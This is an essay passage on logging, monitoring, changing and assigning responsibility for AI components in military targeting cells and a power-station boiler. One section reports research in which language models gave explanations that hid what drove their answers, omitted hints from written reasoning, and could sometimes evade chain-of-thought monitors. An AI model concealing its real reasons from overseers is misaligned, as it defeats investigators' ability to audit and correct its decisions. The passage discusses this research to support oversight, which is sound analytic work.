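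| What the reviewers opened | Analyst: image for 74 seconds, radar report for 31. Officer: summary for 48 seconds, image for 20. Neither opened the site entry |
| Decision and authority | Analyst A17 wrote "launcher or crane truck" before seeing the label, then confirmed "launcher" at 06:58. Officer B03 approved artillery at 07:09 under strike order 12 |
| Reason | "Raised rail visible. Radar report has a vehicle of the same length." |
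| Order issued | Sent to the artillery unit at 07:10:05 with the target's position; the unit acknowledged it at 07:10:09 |
| Observed result | Drone video at 07:31: vehicle destroyed, type not confirmed, casualties unknown |

An investigator could find several weaknesses here within minutes. Nobody checked the 14-month-old entry on the site's purpose. The analyst's first answer was less certain than the final one, and the screen did not show the detector's second most likely label. The label may also have been correct when the image was taken but out of date by the time of the strike, because a launcher can drive away in 57 minutes.

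The viewing times are stronger evidence of neglect than of care. If nobody opened the site entry, nobody read it on that system, but a report can stay open for 31 seconds while the analyst talks to a colleague. Clicks alone are even weaker evidence of care. Small Wars Journal relays a *New Yorker* report that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A log of those clicks would show that somebody was at the screen, but not whether they had considered the evidence.

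The cell may learn weeks later what the vehicle was, so staff should be able to add to the recorded result. They should add a dated entry and leave the original in place.

The Cove proposes a shorter record for Australian units, which would name the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any warning about the training data. Staff would attach a warning when an ally supplied the data, when nobody knew its origin or when the supplier had recently updated the model. The warning would not stop a strike, but it would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review. Riskier recommendations would therefore get more paperwork, but unless the record included the reviewers' actions, it would show little about how well they checked the recommendations.

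### What changes for the boiler

A power station already keeps much of the information needed to reconstruct a decision. Its historian, the archive of past measurements, stores temperatures and flows, while other logs record alarms and the operators' actions. The owner has to add the model's version, inputs and proposal, along with the operator's response, or "expired" if nobody answered.

The plant's data historian can't reliably show what inputs the model received. To save space, many historians store a new value only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount, and they fill the gaps by interpolation. The archive might therefore show exhaust oxygen at 3.5 per cent when the model received 3.3. A model on an outside server may also work from a delayed copy of the plant's data. The logging software should save the inputs at the point where they enter the model.

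Storing the model's inputs takes little space. If the model reads 200 values of 8 bytes each for every proposal and makes 288 proposals a day, the inputs take up about 170 megabytes a year. The operator does not need to write a reason for each routine answer. The alarm log shows how busy the operator was, which is useful context that a targeting cell may lack. An operator who accepted a bad setting during a quiet hour has more to explain than one who was handling an alarm every few seconds.

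### Why replaying a decision is difficult

Given the same image and settings, a detector will normally give the same label, or one very close to it. Language models are less repeatable, partly because engineers usually build in randomness, as CISA and its partners note. Turning that randomness off helps but may not be enough. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and received 80 different answers.

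The cause was the server's workload. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Rounding then gives slightly different totals, which can change one word and then the rest of the answer. When the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. An owner who hosts the model could accept the slower speed, but anyone else must save the output itself, because running the prompt again may never reproduce it.

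An investigator can still test how a different input would have changed the summary by running the language model many times with each input. If the model describes the site as military in 97 of 100 runs with the old database entry and in 6 of 100 with a corrected one, the old entry made a large difference to the summary. If the figures are 97 and 95, the entry made little difference and the investigator should look for another cause. Neither result establishes what the officer would have done with a different summary.

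These runs require the original model, which the supplier may have changed or retired. For example, to rerun a summary that Claude wrote in early 2026, an investigator would need the same version of Claude, a product the Pentagon has since removed from its systems. If no one kept a working copy, only the saved output remains. A buyer can keep the model file for any version it hosts, or require the supplier to preserve each version for as long as the related records are kept.

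The cause of an error is harder to find when several models run in a chain. In the sample record, the summary may have repeated the detector's label, and the officer may have read the two as separate pieces of evidence. Every component should therefore save its input and output under a shared record number. An investigator can then replace the label with "fuel truck", run the later components again and see whether the summary still describes a launcher.

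Clocks that disagree can make logged events appear in the wrong sequence. Suppose an analyst's workstation runs 20 seconds slow and logs a rejection at 14:02:10, while an accurate fire-control computer logs the order to fire at 14:02:20. The officer appears to have ignored the rejection, but it actually came at 14:02:30, ten seconds after the order. Engineers should synchronise the clocks and log any known error. They should also ensure that each order includes the number of the approval it relies on, so that investigators can tell the approval came first without relying on clocks.

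Field units may have no connection for days, and headquarters may update the model and data in the meantime, so each device needs to keep a local record of the versions it was using. If the enemy captures a device, encryption can limit the exposure of its records, provided the device can write them but only headquarters holds the key to read them.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

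Asking a language model why it recommended a target may not solve these problems. The model will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is another output and may not describe what produced the recommendation.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the steps it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

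Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

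The same failure could occur in targeting. A model might classify a vehicle as hostile because a note from the previous shift described it that way, but cite only the vehicle's shape in its written reasons. An investigator who trusted those reasons would examine the image and never find the note.

Both studies used models that are now old, and a model can easily follow a hint without writing out its reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks too hard to solve without writing it out. Written reasoning is therefore worth saving as a source of leads. An investigator can use it to form a theory about what caused a decision, then test the theory by changing the input. For industrial plants, CISA and its partners call it "an open question"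 whether tools for explaining AI models are adequate.

### Making changes to the log visible

A complete record is of little use if someone can edit it undetected after a strike goes wrong. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code.

1. The software calculates a hash of the first record.
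2. It joins that hash to the second record and calculates a new hash from the two together. It repeats this for every later record, so each hash depends on everything before it.
3. At fixed intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the unit's control, such as an inspector general.
4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the hashes held outside.

When each record's hash is calculated partly from the previous one, changing "fuel truck" to "launcher" in record 417 changes its hash and every hash after it. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all of them in seconds, so a copy of the latest hash needs to be kept where that person can't alter it. If a targeting cell handles 1,000 targets a day and sends a hash out every hour, up to about 42 records at a time have no outside protection. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long,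 so even a field unit with a weak radio link could send one often.

The chain cannot detect a lie entered at the time or a decision that nobody recorded. Engineers can make omissions harder by having the fire-control computer reject any order without a record number, but a logging fault could then stop a unit from defending itself. For urgent defence, the computer should accept an order without one and create a local record. The boiler is simpler because the plant can switch off the model and continue in its fallback mode if logging fails.

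### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it runs. For most systems the Act does not list which details to record, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the log must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A plant owner could sensibly adopt a similar list.

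The supplier and the plant owner must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The supplier must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for a boiler, because years of burning with too little oxygen can corrode its tubes, and by the time a tube bursts the owner could lawfully have deleted the logs of most of the model's proposals.

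These duties, like the Act's other high-risk requirements, do not apply yet. The amending law that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. An owner buying a model now may therefore have to decide for itself how detailed the log should be.

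The Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence. For those systems, the nearest equivalent is the US Senate committee's proposal to require records of target-selection data and logic. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, goes further by also requiring records of "human operator actions" sufficient for a review after an engagement. Those actions are the best evidence of whether a person exercised judgment. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apparently apply to the Maven Smart System (MSS). However, it would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it sets no retention period.

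"Decision logic" is hard to record for a learned model, which has no written rules to copy. The practical equivalent is the model file, settings and inputs, which let an investigator rerun the decision. If the Pentagon accepted a generated explanation instead, it could technically comply while keeping weak evidence. The committee's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has sections titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs" and "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". Judging by their titles, these sections would help investigators trace an output to its sources and list the system's parts.

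The GAO's accountability framework is guidance for US agencies and their auditors. In *Veterans Affairs*, a GAO director's testimony, Harris (2025) describes the framework's 31 practices, grouped under four principles: nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. One practice is to document the sources of the data used to build a model. Another is to catalogue a system's components with their specifications and settings.

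These practices mostly document the system, while the Senate's proposal concerns particular decisions. An owner needs both kinds of record. An agency with an excellent catalogue could still be unable to explain why a particular truck became a target, and an investigator with only the decision record wouldn't know what "detector 4.2" was.

When records are required, someone also has to check them. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024. The GAO found that the department's inventory lacked some required information and had errors in other entries. According to Harris, the department had still not made the recommended correction by September 2025.

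### Secrecy, retention and cost

Classification limits who can read the logs. Military investigators and inspectors general can usually obtain the clearances, but the family of someone killed in a strike cannot. Kelly's bill would give Congress's defence committees a classified briefing on the proposed incident repository at least twice a year. The briefing would cover trends, risks and corrective actions, so members might learn that mislabelled trucks are a common problem without seeing the record of any one strike.

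Using an ally's system makes a decision harder to reconstruct. In The Cove's 90-second scenario, the recommendation comes from a partner's model and rests on sixteen hours of work by partner staff whom the Australian commander has never met. Australia could log what appeared on the commander's screen, but the underlying data and model records might belong to the partner. The two countries should agree on access to those records before they share the tool, since a government has little reason to release them after a disputed strike.

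Intelligence officers have good reason to worry about detailed logs. An enemy who obtained a single archive of targets, sources and detector thresholds would learn whom to arrest and how to hide. One solution is to keep the most sensitive details in a separate sealed file. The main record might read "human source, reliable, 11 hours old" and include a hash of the sealed file, so that a judge or inspector can confirm that nobody has altered it. The software should add random data to the file before calculating the hash, or someone could test a list of suspected names until one matched. The drawback of sealing is that an outside reader must trust somebody else's description of the source.

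The owner should decide how long to keep a record based on how long someone might need to reconstruct the decision. Many countries set no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so the owner should keep strike records for decades, along with the software needed to read them. Records of detections that nobody acted on could be deleted sooner, though the owner should keep a random sample to study the errors. If staff verify records through a chain of hashes, one for each record, they can delete an expired record, keep its hash and still verify the rest.

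Automatic logging takes a reviewer no time, but writing a reason does, so commanders may object that heavy logging slows operations. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time, or one extra person on one shift. Each reason would add 2.5 per cent to a 20-minute review. It would take more than a third of the time available to a lone reviewer with 86 seconds per target, but a review that short is already inadequate.

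Logging can also change how people behave. If commanders use viewing times to rank analysts, analysts will learn to leave windows open and will copy stock phrases from one target to the next when giving reasons. An owner can reduce this by keeping the times out of routine performance reviews and opening them for investigations and random audits. Analysts will still know the times exist, so some will probably still write their reasons to satisfy an investigator.

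## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing the component in service

The audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct a failure, but the owner can also use it to notice trouble early. An official authorises a component on the strength of tests of one version in known conditions, and both the version and the conditions can change within weeks. After release, the owner therefore needs a routine:

- Watch the component's inputs and outputs, and how often people override it.
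- Compare its recommendations with what turned out to be true.
- Investigate near misses, meaning errors that could have done harm but didn't.
- Retest after any change that could affect the results.
- Rehearse working without the component.

The guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partners starts with an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. In the targeting cell, the ranking algorithm and the language model both use the detector's labels, so withdrawing the detector also affects both of them. The agencies also advise owners to define a known good state for the plant, so staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. In their worked example, a model predicts when equipment will need downtime. Software flags predictions outside the usual range, and operators follow the model's performance on the screens they already use.

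### How drift shows

Drift is a change in performance over time because the data or the world no longer resembles what the model was trained and tested on. If the power station starts burning wetter fuel, the boiler model receives readings outside the range of its earlier data, which a simple range check will detect. If soot builds up on the boiler tubes, the best oxygen setting for a given set of readings may change while every reading stays within its usual range, so a range check would miss the drift. A targeting cell also faces an enemy who causes drift on purpose, for example by mounting launchers on ordinary lorries.

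Some signs that performance may have changed appear before anyone knows the outcomes. The detector may suddenly label more objects as launchers, its confidence scores may fall, or its results may differ more often from those of a second sensor. These signs justify a closer look, but each can mislead. The enemy may have moved more launchers into the area, and a detector can give an inflatable decoy a high confidence score. To find out whether performance has changed, the owner has to compare the detector's recommendations with what was actually there.

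### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a component's normal error rate is 5 per cent and the owner wants to know if it has doubled to 10. The owner accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5 per cent significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling (80 per cent power). With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of cases needed is approximately

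*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching the rise. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, the formula gives (0.611 / 0.05)², or about 150 cases with known outcomes. Those cases would contain 7 or 8 errors on average at the old rate and 15 at the new rate. Because errors come in whole numbers, the owner can't meet both targets exactly. An alarm set at 12 or more errors has a 7 per cent chance of going off falsely and an 83 per cent chance of catching the doubling. At 13 or more, the chances are 4 and 75 per cent.

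Smaller changes take far more evidence:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Known outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 45 |
| 10% | about 150 |
| 7.5% | about 540 |
| 6% | about 3,100 |

An owner who repeats this test every day will eventually get a false alarm. A running tally works better. Each error adds 13 points, each correct case subtracts one, and the total never goes below zero. At a 5 per cent error rate the tally tends to fall back to zero, while at 10 per cent it tends to climb. The owner chooses the alarm level by simulating how often the tally would reach it when nothing is wrong.

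A boiler produces outcomes quickly. If the model writes all 288 daily settings itself, the plant collects 150 outcomes in about 12 and a half hours. If an operator accepts 100 proposals a day, collecting them takes a day and a half. Proposals made five minutes apart are similar, so the owner should wait somewhat longer than the formula suggests, but the wait is still only a matter of days.

A targeting cell may never learn whether many of its judgments were right. The strike often destroys the evidence, nobody can visit the site, and survivors' accounts may remain in dispute for years, as Barakat's has. When an analyst rejects a target, usually nobody goes back to find out what it was. Suppose a cell handles 1,000 recommendations a day and finds out whether 20 of them were right. It needs seven and a half days to collect 150 outcomes. If the component's error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%,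 it will have made about 750 wrong recommendations in that time instead of 375.

Those 20 cases are also unlikely to be typical. An explosion may confirm that a target was a launcher full of fuel, but a burnt-out farm truck can look much like any other burnt-out vehicle. The cell can reduce this bias by drawing a random sample of recommendations each day, including rejected ones, and having separate analysts check them against later images and other sources. At half an hour each, 20 cases would take ten hours of staff time. Some would still remain "unknown", and the cell should report that number next to the error rate.

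### What a falling override rate means

The override rate depends on both the component's errors and the reviewers' behaviour, because it includes the wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and the right ones that they reject. Managers may still treat overrides as a substitute for outcomes because overrides are easy to count.

| | Starting point | Better model | Less attentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
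| Recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that reviewers catch | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Right ones that reviewers reject | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Override rate | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Errors approved per 1,000 recommendations | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

The override rate has fallen by a third in both right-hand columns, so a dashboard would show the same line for each, although one cell approves ten times as many errors as the other. Planted-error tests can distinguish them. If reviewers still catch nine planted errors in ten, the model has probably improved. A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from drift or from a new shift that hasn't learned to trust sound advice.

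### Which changes reopen which tests

Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models have made the approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. They are right about anything that changes as often as a language model, but retesting everything after every change would be so slow that staff would look for ways to avoid it. The owner should decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

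| Change | What may go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It makes errors in different places, and users expect the old ones | All tests: component, users, attack and degraded data |
| New prompt or threshold | The balance between misses and false flags shifts | Saved test cases; user tests if the output looks different |
| New or altered data feed | Units, delays or image quality differ | Component tests with that feed, including its loss |
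| New theatre of operations | Terrain, vehicles and the share of real targets differ | Error rates on local images; local decoys |
| New user group | Reviewers catch fewer errors | User tests and planted errors |

A new type of fuel for the boiler is equivalent to a new theatre of operations. The official who accepted the original risk should decide whether to approve any change that requires repeating tests. A deputy can approve a small change, such as a reworded prompt, once it has passed the saved test cases.

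CISA and its partners advise plant owners to keep refining models with new plant data, which counters drift. But each refinement produces a new model with no performance record, so an owner who updates weekly may never collect enough outcomes to know how well any version works. For a boiler, scheduled updates a few times a year are probably better, unless monitoring finds a problem.

### Replacing one language model with another

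The Pentagon's removal of Claude after its contract dispute with Anthropic is the largest known change of this kind. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In their view, the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

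A replacement model can have a better average score and still be unsafe. Suppose a cell asks both models 1,000 saved questions with known answers. The old model gets 50 wrong and the new one 40, but they share only 15 of these errors. The new model therefore fails on 25 questions that the old one answered correctly. Analysts who have learned to double-check the old model's weak subjects have no reason to suspect the new model's answers to those 25.

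A careful replacement would go through these stages:

1. Engineers run both models on the saved questions and examine every case where the answers differ in substance.
2. They rewrite the prompts, since wording that suited the old model may not suit the new one, and run the questions again.
3. The new model runs in shadow mode alongside the old one.
4. Analysts use it in an exercise with planted errors, to measure whether they still catch as many.
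5. One cell adopts it first, and engineers keep the old model ready in case they have to go back.

The Pentagon could follow the last step only until its deadline for removing Claude. After that, a cell that found a serious fault in the new model would have to use a third model or work by hand.

Time is the main constraint. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's May draft would set 30 days as the legal objective for platforms that serve many parts of the department. It would also require a registry of each system's versions and performance. Supporters of a deadline can fairly say that old models also have faults, and that slow approval leaves troops with those faults.

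At 20 known outcomes a day, a cell could collect 150 in about a week of shadow running, so 30 days is enough to notice that a new model makes twice as many errors. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 6 per cent would take about five months. A 30-day process can screen out bad models but can't establish that a new one is as good as the old, and the authorisation should record this limit. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

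The same House draft would order the Pentagon to write rules for fielding systems quickly after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". Unlike the current weapons directive, those rules would explicitly cover software that recommends targets or "materially" influences decisions to use force, a description that fits the Maven Smart System (MSS) well.

Emergency changes need a shorter approval route. Anyone on duty should be able to make a change that reduces what the component does, such as switching it off or removing a permission. A change that adds to what it does, such as an overnight retraining to recognise a new vehicle, should need approval from the risk-accepting official or a named deputy who is always reachable. That approval should expire after, say, 72 hours, so that an emergency change does not become the normal configuration unnoticed.

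### Working without the component

Staff should know before a crisis which conditions call for fallback mode. Reasonable triggers include:

- the error tally reaches its alarm level;
- conditions leave the operating envelope, as when snow falls on a detector approved for desert;
- a data feed fails or its readings contradict an independent sensor;
- the software version differs from the authorised one;
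- someone suspects tampering;
- too few reviewers are on duty to check the output.

The boiler operator should be able to order fallback at any time without asking permission, since it uses only a little extra fuel. In the targeting cell, an analyst could stop using a doubtful label, and the shift commander could switch off the detector for the whole cell. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, and evidence that someone has found and fixed the cause. Fallback can also be partial. A cell that distrusts the language model's summaries can keep using the detector and read the reports itself.

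A plant can usually fall back on the control system it used before the AI, but a targeting cell has no equivalent. If 20 people using MSS can match the old cell of 2,000, then by the old methods they would handle only about a hundredth of the targets. A commander who plans to continue at full speed in fallback mode will be unable to do so, and will be tempted to keep using a component that nobody trusts. The realistic choice is to decide beforehand which targets come first and let the others wait. Some of those left waiting may be launchers that then fire, so the fallback triggers for a cell under attack need more thought than those for a boiler.

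### Whether staff keep the skill

Fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. CISA and its partners warn that plant staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. They recommend training staff to check a model against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

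A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short time, but the researchers did not randomise who got AI. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might explain part of the fall. The study is a reason to measure the same thing in a control room or a targeting cell, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

Some skills last better than others when people rely on automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what had failed. If the same is true of industrial operators, someone who can still turn the valves may have lost the habit of asking whether the readings make sense, which is the ability that matters most when operators have to take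 over.

New staff may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without. The quiz came soon after a single session, so it is weak evidence of what happens over years on the job.

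According to the Arms Control Association, the US Senate committee's draft defence bill includes a proposal from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton to have the Pentagon study the loss of "essential warfighter skills". Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), sets out a sensible research design. Researchers would measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it and after they lose it, and how long they then take to recover. They would also identify the jobs where lost skills are hardest to regain, and assess whether training prepares people for operations in which the AI is missing, damaged or under attack.

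The first report is due a year after the bill becomes law, but the study could start as late as 1 August 2027. If the bill became law in December 2026, researchers might have only four months of work to report. Findings from the long-term studies would follow two years later. Measuring people before they use AI will be difficult because more than 100,000 people in the force already use MSS, so the Pentagon would do well to test recruits and newly connected units now.

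An owner can start rehearsing work without the model before the results are in. A plant can run one shift a month without it, and a targeting cell can work through an old set of images without labels. Each should record speed and errors and compare them with those from earlier rehearsals. Some rehearsals should be unannounced, because a real failure will come without warning. The targeting cell should hold its rehearsals in exercises, where a slow answer does no harm.

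### Responding to incidents

CISA and its partners tell owners to add AI to their existing incident plans, covering both attacks and ordinary failures. The plan should explain how to bypass or replace the component. If the boiler model starts proposing dangerously low oxygen, staff may not know at first whether the cause is drift, a faulty sensor or an intruder. The operator should switch to fallback mode, and engineers should save the logs and the model file before restoring anything, since restoring a clean copy may erase the evidence. They can then check the sensor against an independent one and test the last known good version of the model before returning it to service.

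The supplier may already know about the fault from another customer. The agencies want suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, as well as the usual security flaws. For defence, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports on an October proposal to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

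Serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, so near misses matter a great deal. The Senate committee's proposed repository would collect incident reports in one place, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*.

The House subcommittee's draft counts an event as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Labeling a fuel truck as a launcher would qualify even if an analyst catches the detector's error. It is less clear whether a strike based on an outdated database entry would qualify, because every model may have worked as designed. For problems that need a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before anyone continued to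 use the system.

These schemes depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes, and aviation has the longest experience of that. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

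NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver excludes crimes and accidents. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports, so people can see that their reports are used.

The House draft adopts part of this model. It emphasises "non-punitive reporting" and would protect service members, civilians and contractors from retaliation for a report made in good faith. But the Pentagon would collect the reports itself, and the draft contains no guarantee that the reporter's name will be kept from commanders. An analyst who nearly approved a strike on a bus might not trust that arrangement. An office outside the chain of command, with authority to remove names, would be closer to what worked in aviation. The protection should not extend to deliberate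 wrongdoing, and strike records must stay open to investigators whether or not anyone has filed a report.

Monitoring also requires enough staff to read the reports. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. If only one MSS user in 100 filed one report a year, there would be about 1,000 reports a year, or more than one per working day for each of three people.

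Even a well-staffed repository can't show how often a component fails, because people choose what to report. A unit that files 40 near misses may be more honest than one that files none. If commanders rank units by the number of reports, units will stop filing them. Commanders should instead use the reports to find faults and estimate the error rate from random samples.

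## Establishing responsibility when a decision causes harm

Near-miss schemes protect people who report mistakes, because nobody was hurt and everyone can learn. When a strike or a boiler explosion has killed someone, the families want to know who is responsible. Legal responsibility involves several questions, each with its own test, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no soldier committed a crime.

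In the sample record from the targeting cell, the analyst first described a vehicle as "launcher or crane truck", then confirmed "launcher" after seeing the detector's label. The officer approved the strike without opening the 14-month-old entry on what the site was for. Suppose the vehicle was a crane truck and the artillery killed two road workers.

### What has to be proved

Under international law, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy to establish, because a state answers for what its armed forces do in war, even when they exceed their orders or use software. The breach is harder to prove. The main obligation is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so the dispute would be over whether the officer could have checked the site entry or waited for a newer image. Some lawyers also argue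 that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. Whether it was reasonable to trust the detector depends on its error rate, which the state can keep secret.

Such cases often end without a ruling. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability.

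A commander who knowingly orders an attack on civilians is directly guilty of a crime. Command responsibility instead covers a commander's failure to control subordinates, and The Cove traces it to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A prosecutor must prove that a subordinate committed or was about to commit a breach, that the commander knew or should have known from information they had, and that the commander failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish the breach.

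An AI component makes the first two elements of command responsibility harder to prove. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, and if the analyst and the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The commander can also say, often truthfully, that they did not know how the model would behave. The Cove describes commanders answering for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". A signed risk acceptance weakens that defence. If the commander read in it that two flags in three would be false, and then let reviews shrink to a few seconds, they had the relevant information.

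For an operator such as the analyst, the usual question is whether they were negligent, meaning that they owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that job, and so caused the harm. US military law can also punish neglect as dereliction of duty. Nobody has settled how a reasonable analyst treats an AI detector's label. If everyone on the shift approves targets after a minute, that looks like the standard. Causation is also uncertain, because the officer could argue that opening the site entry would have changed nothing, since the site was listed as "military" there too.

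A supplier is generally liable for a product only if there is proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Even a sound detector gets some labels wrong, so one wrong label does not prove a defect. Victims' families would have to show that the detector was worse than it should have been, which takes test data they don't have. The Supreme Court gave American military suppliers a further defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). They are not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It is unclear what a "reasonably precise" specification would be for a learned model.

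These claims are even harder to win when the harm happens in war. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of the airliner's passengers against the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. The road workers' families would probably do no better in an American court.

An organisation's duty to explain and repair harm requires the least proof, because it depends only on the organisation having caused the harm. The organisation should find out what happened, tell the victims, compensate them and fix the cause. Much of this duty is policy rather than enforceable law. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks and the families got an explanation, but it later decided to discipline nobody. When a decision involves AI, the organisation may be unable to explain it even internally, especially if the supplier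 has retired the model.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly answerable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns in use can change the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators cannot always foresee or control what it does.
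3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for the harm that results.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either, so nobody does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and then considered who that might be when a weapon chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and they do not control its later choices. The commander's orders do not determine which target it picks. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

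Neither argument fits the targeting cell exactly, because its detector doesn't learn in service and an officer approves each strike. But a fixed model's individual errors are still hard to predict, and an officer who has only ten seconds and a yellow box to go on has little control over the decision, even though the record shows their approval. A responsibility gap could therefore appear in a decision-support system too.

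One reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable system are responsible for choosing to do so. If a targeting cell's own tests suggest that its reviewers approve about five mistaken targets a day, the commander can foresee such mistakes without knowing which targets they will involve.

This answers much of Matthias's argument, because responsibility seldom requires foreseeing the exact harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without knowing which child would step out. But it makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, which may have been justified. If the old method would have produced ten mistakes a day, the commander chose well, and the families of the dead still have nobody to blame. This part of the problem is much older than AI, since the same is true when an artillery shell goes astray through no one's fault.

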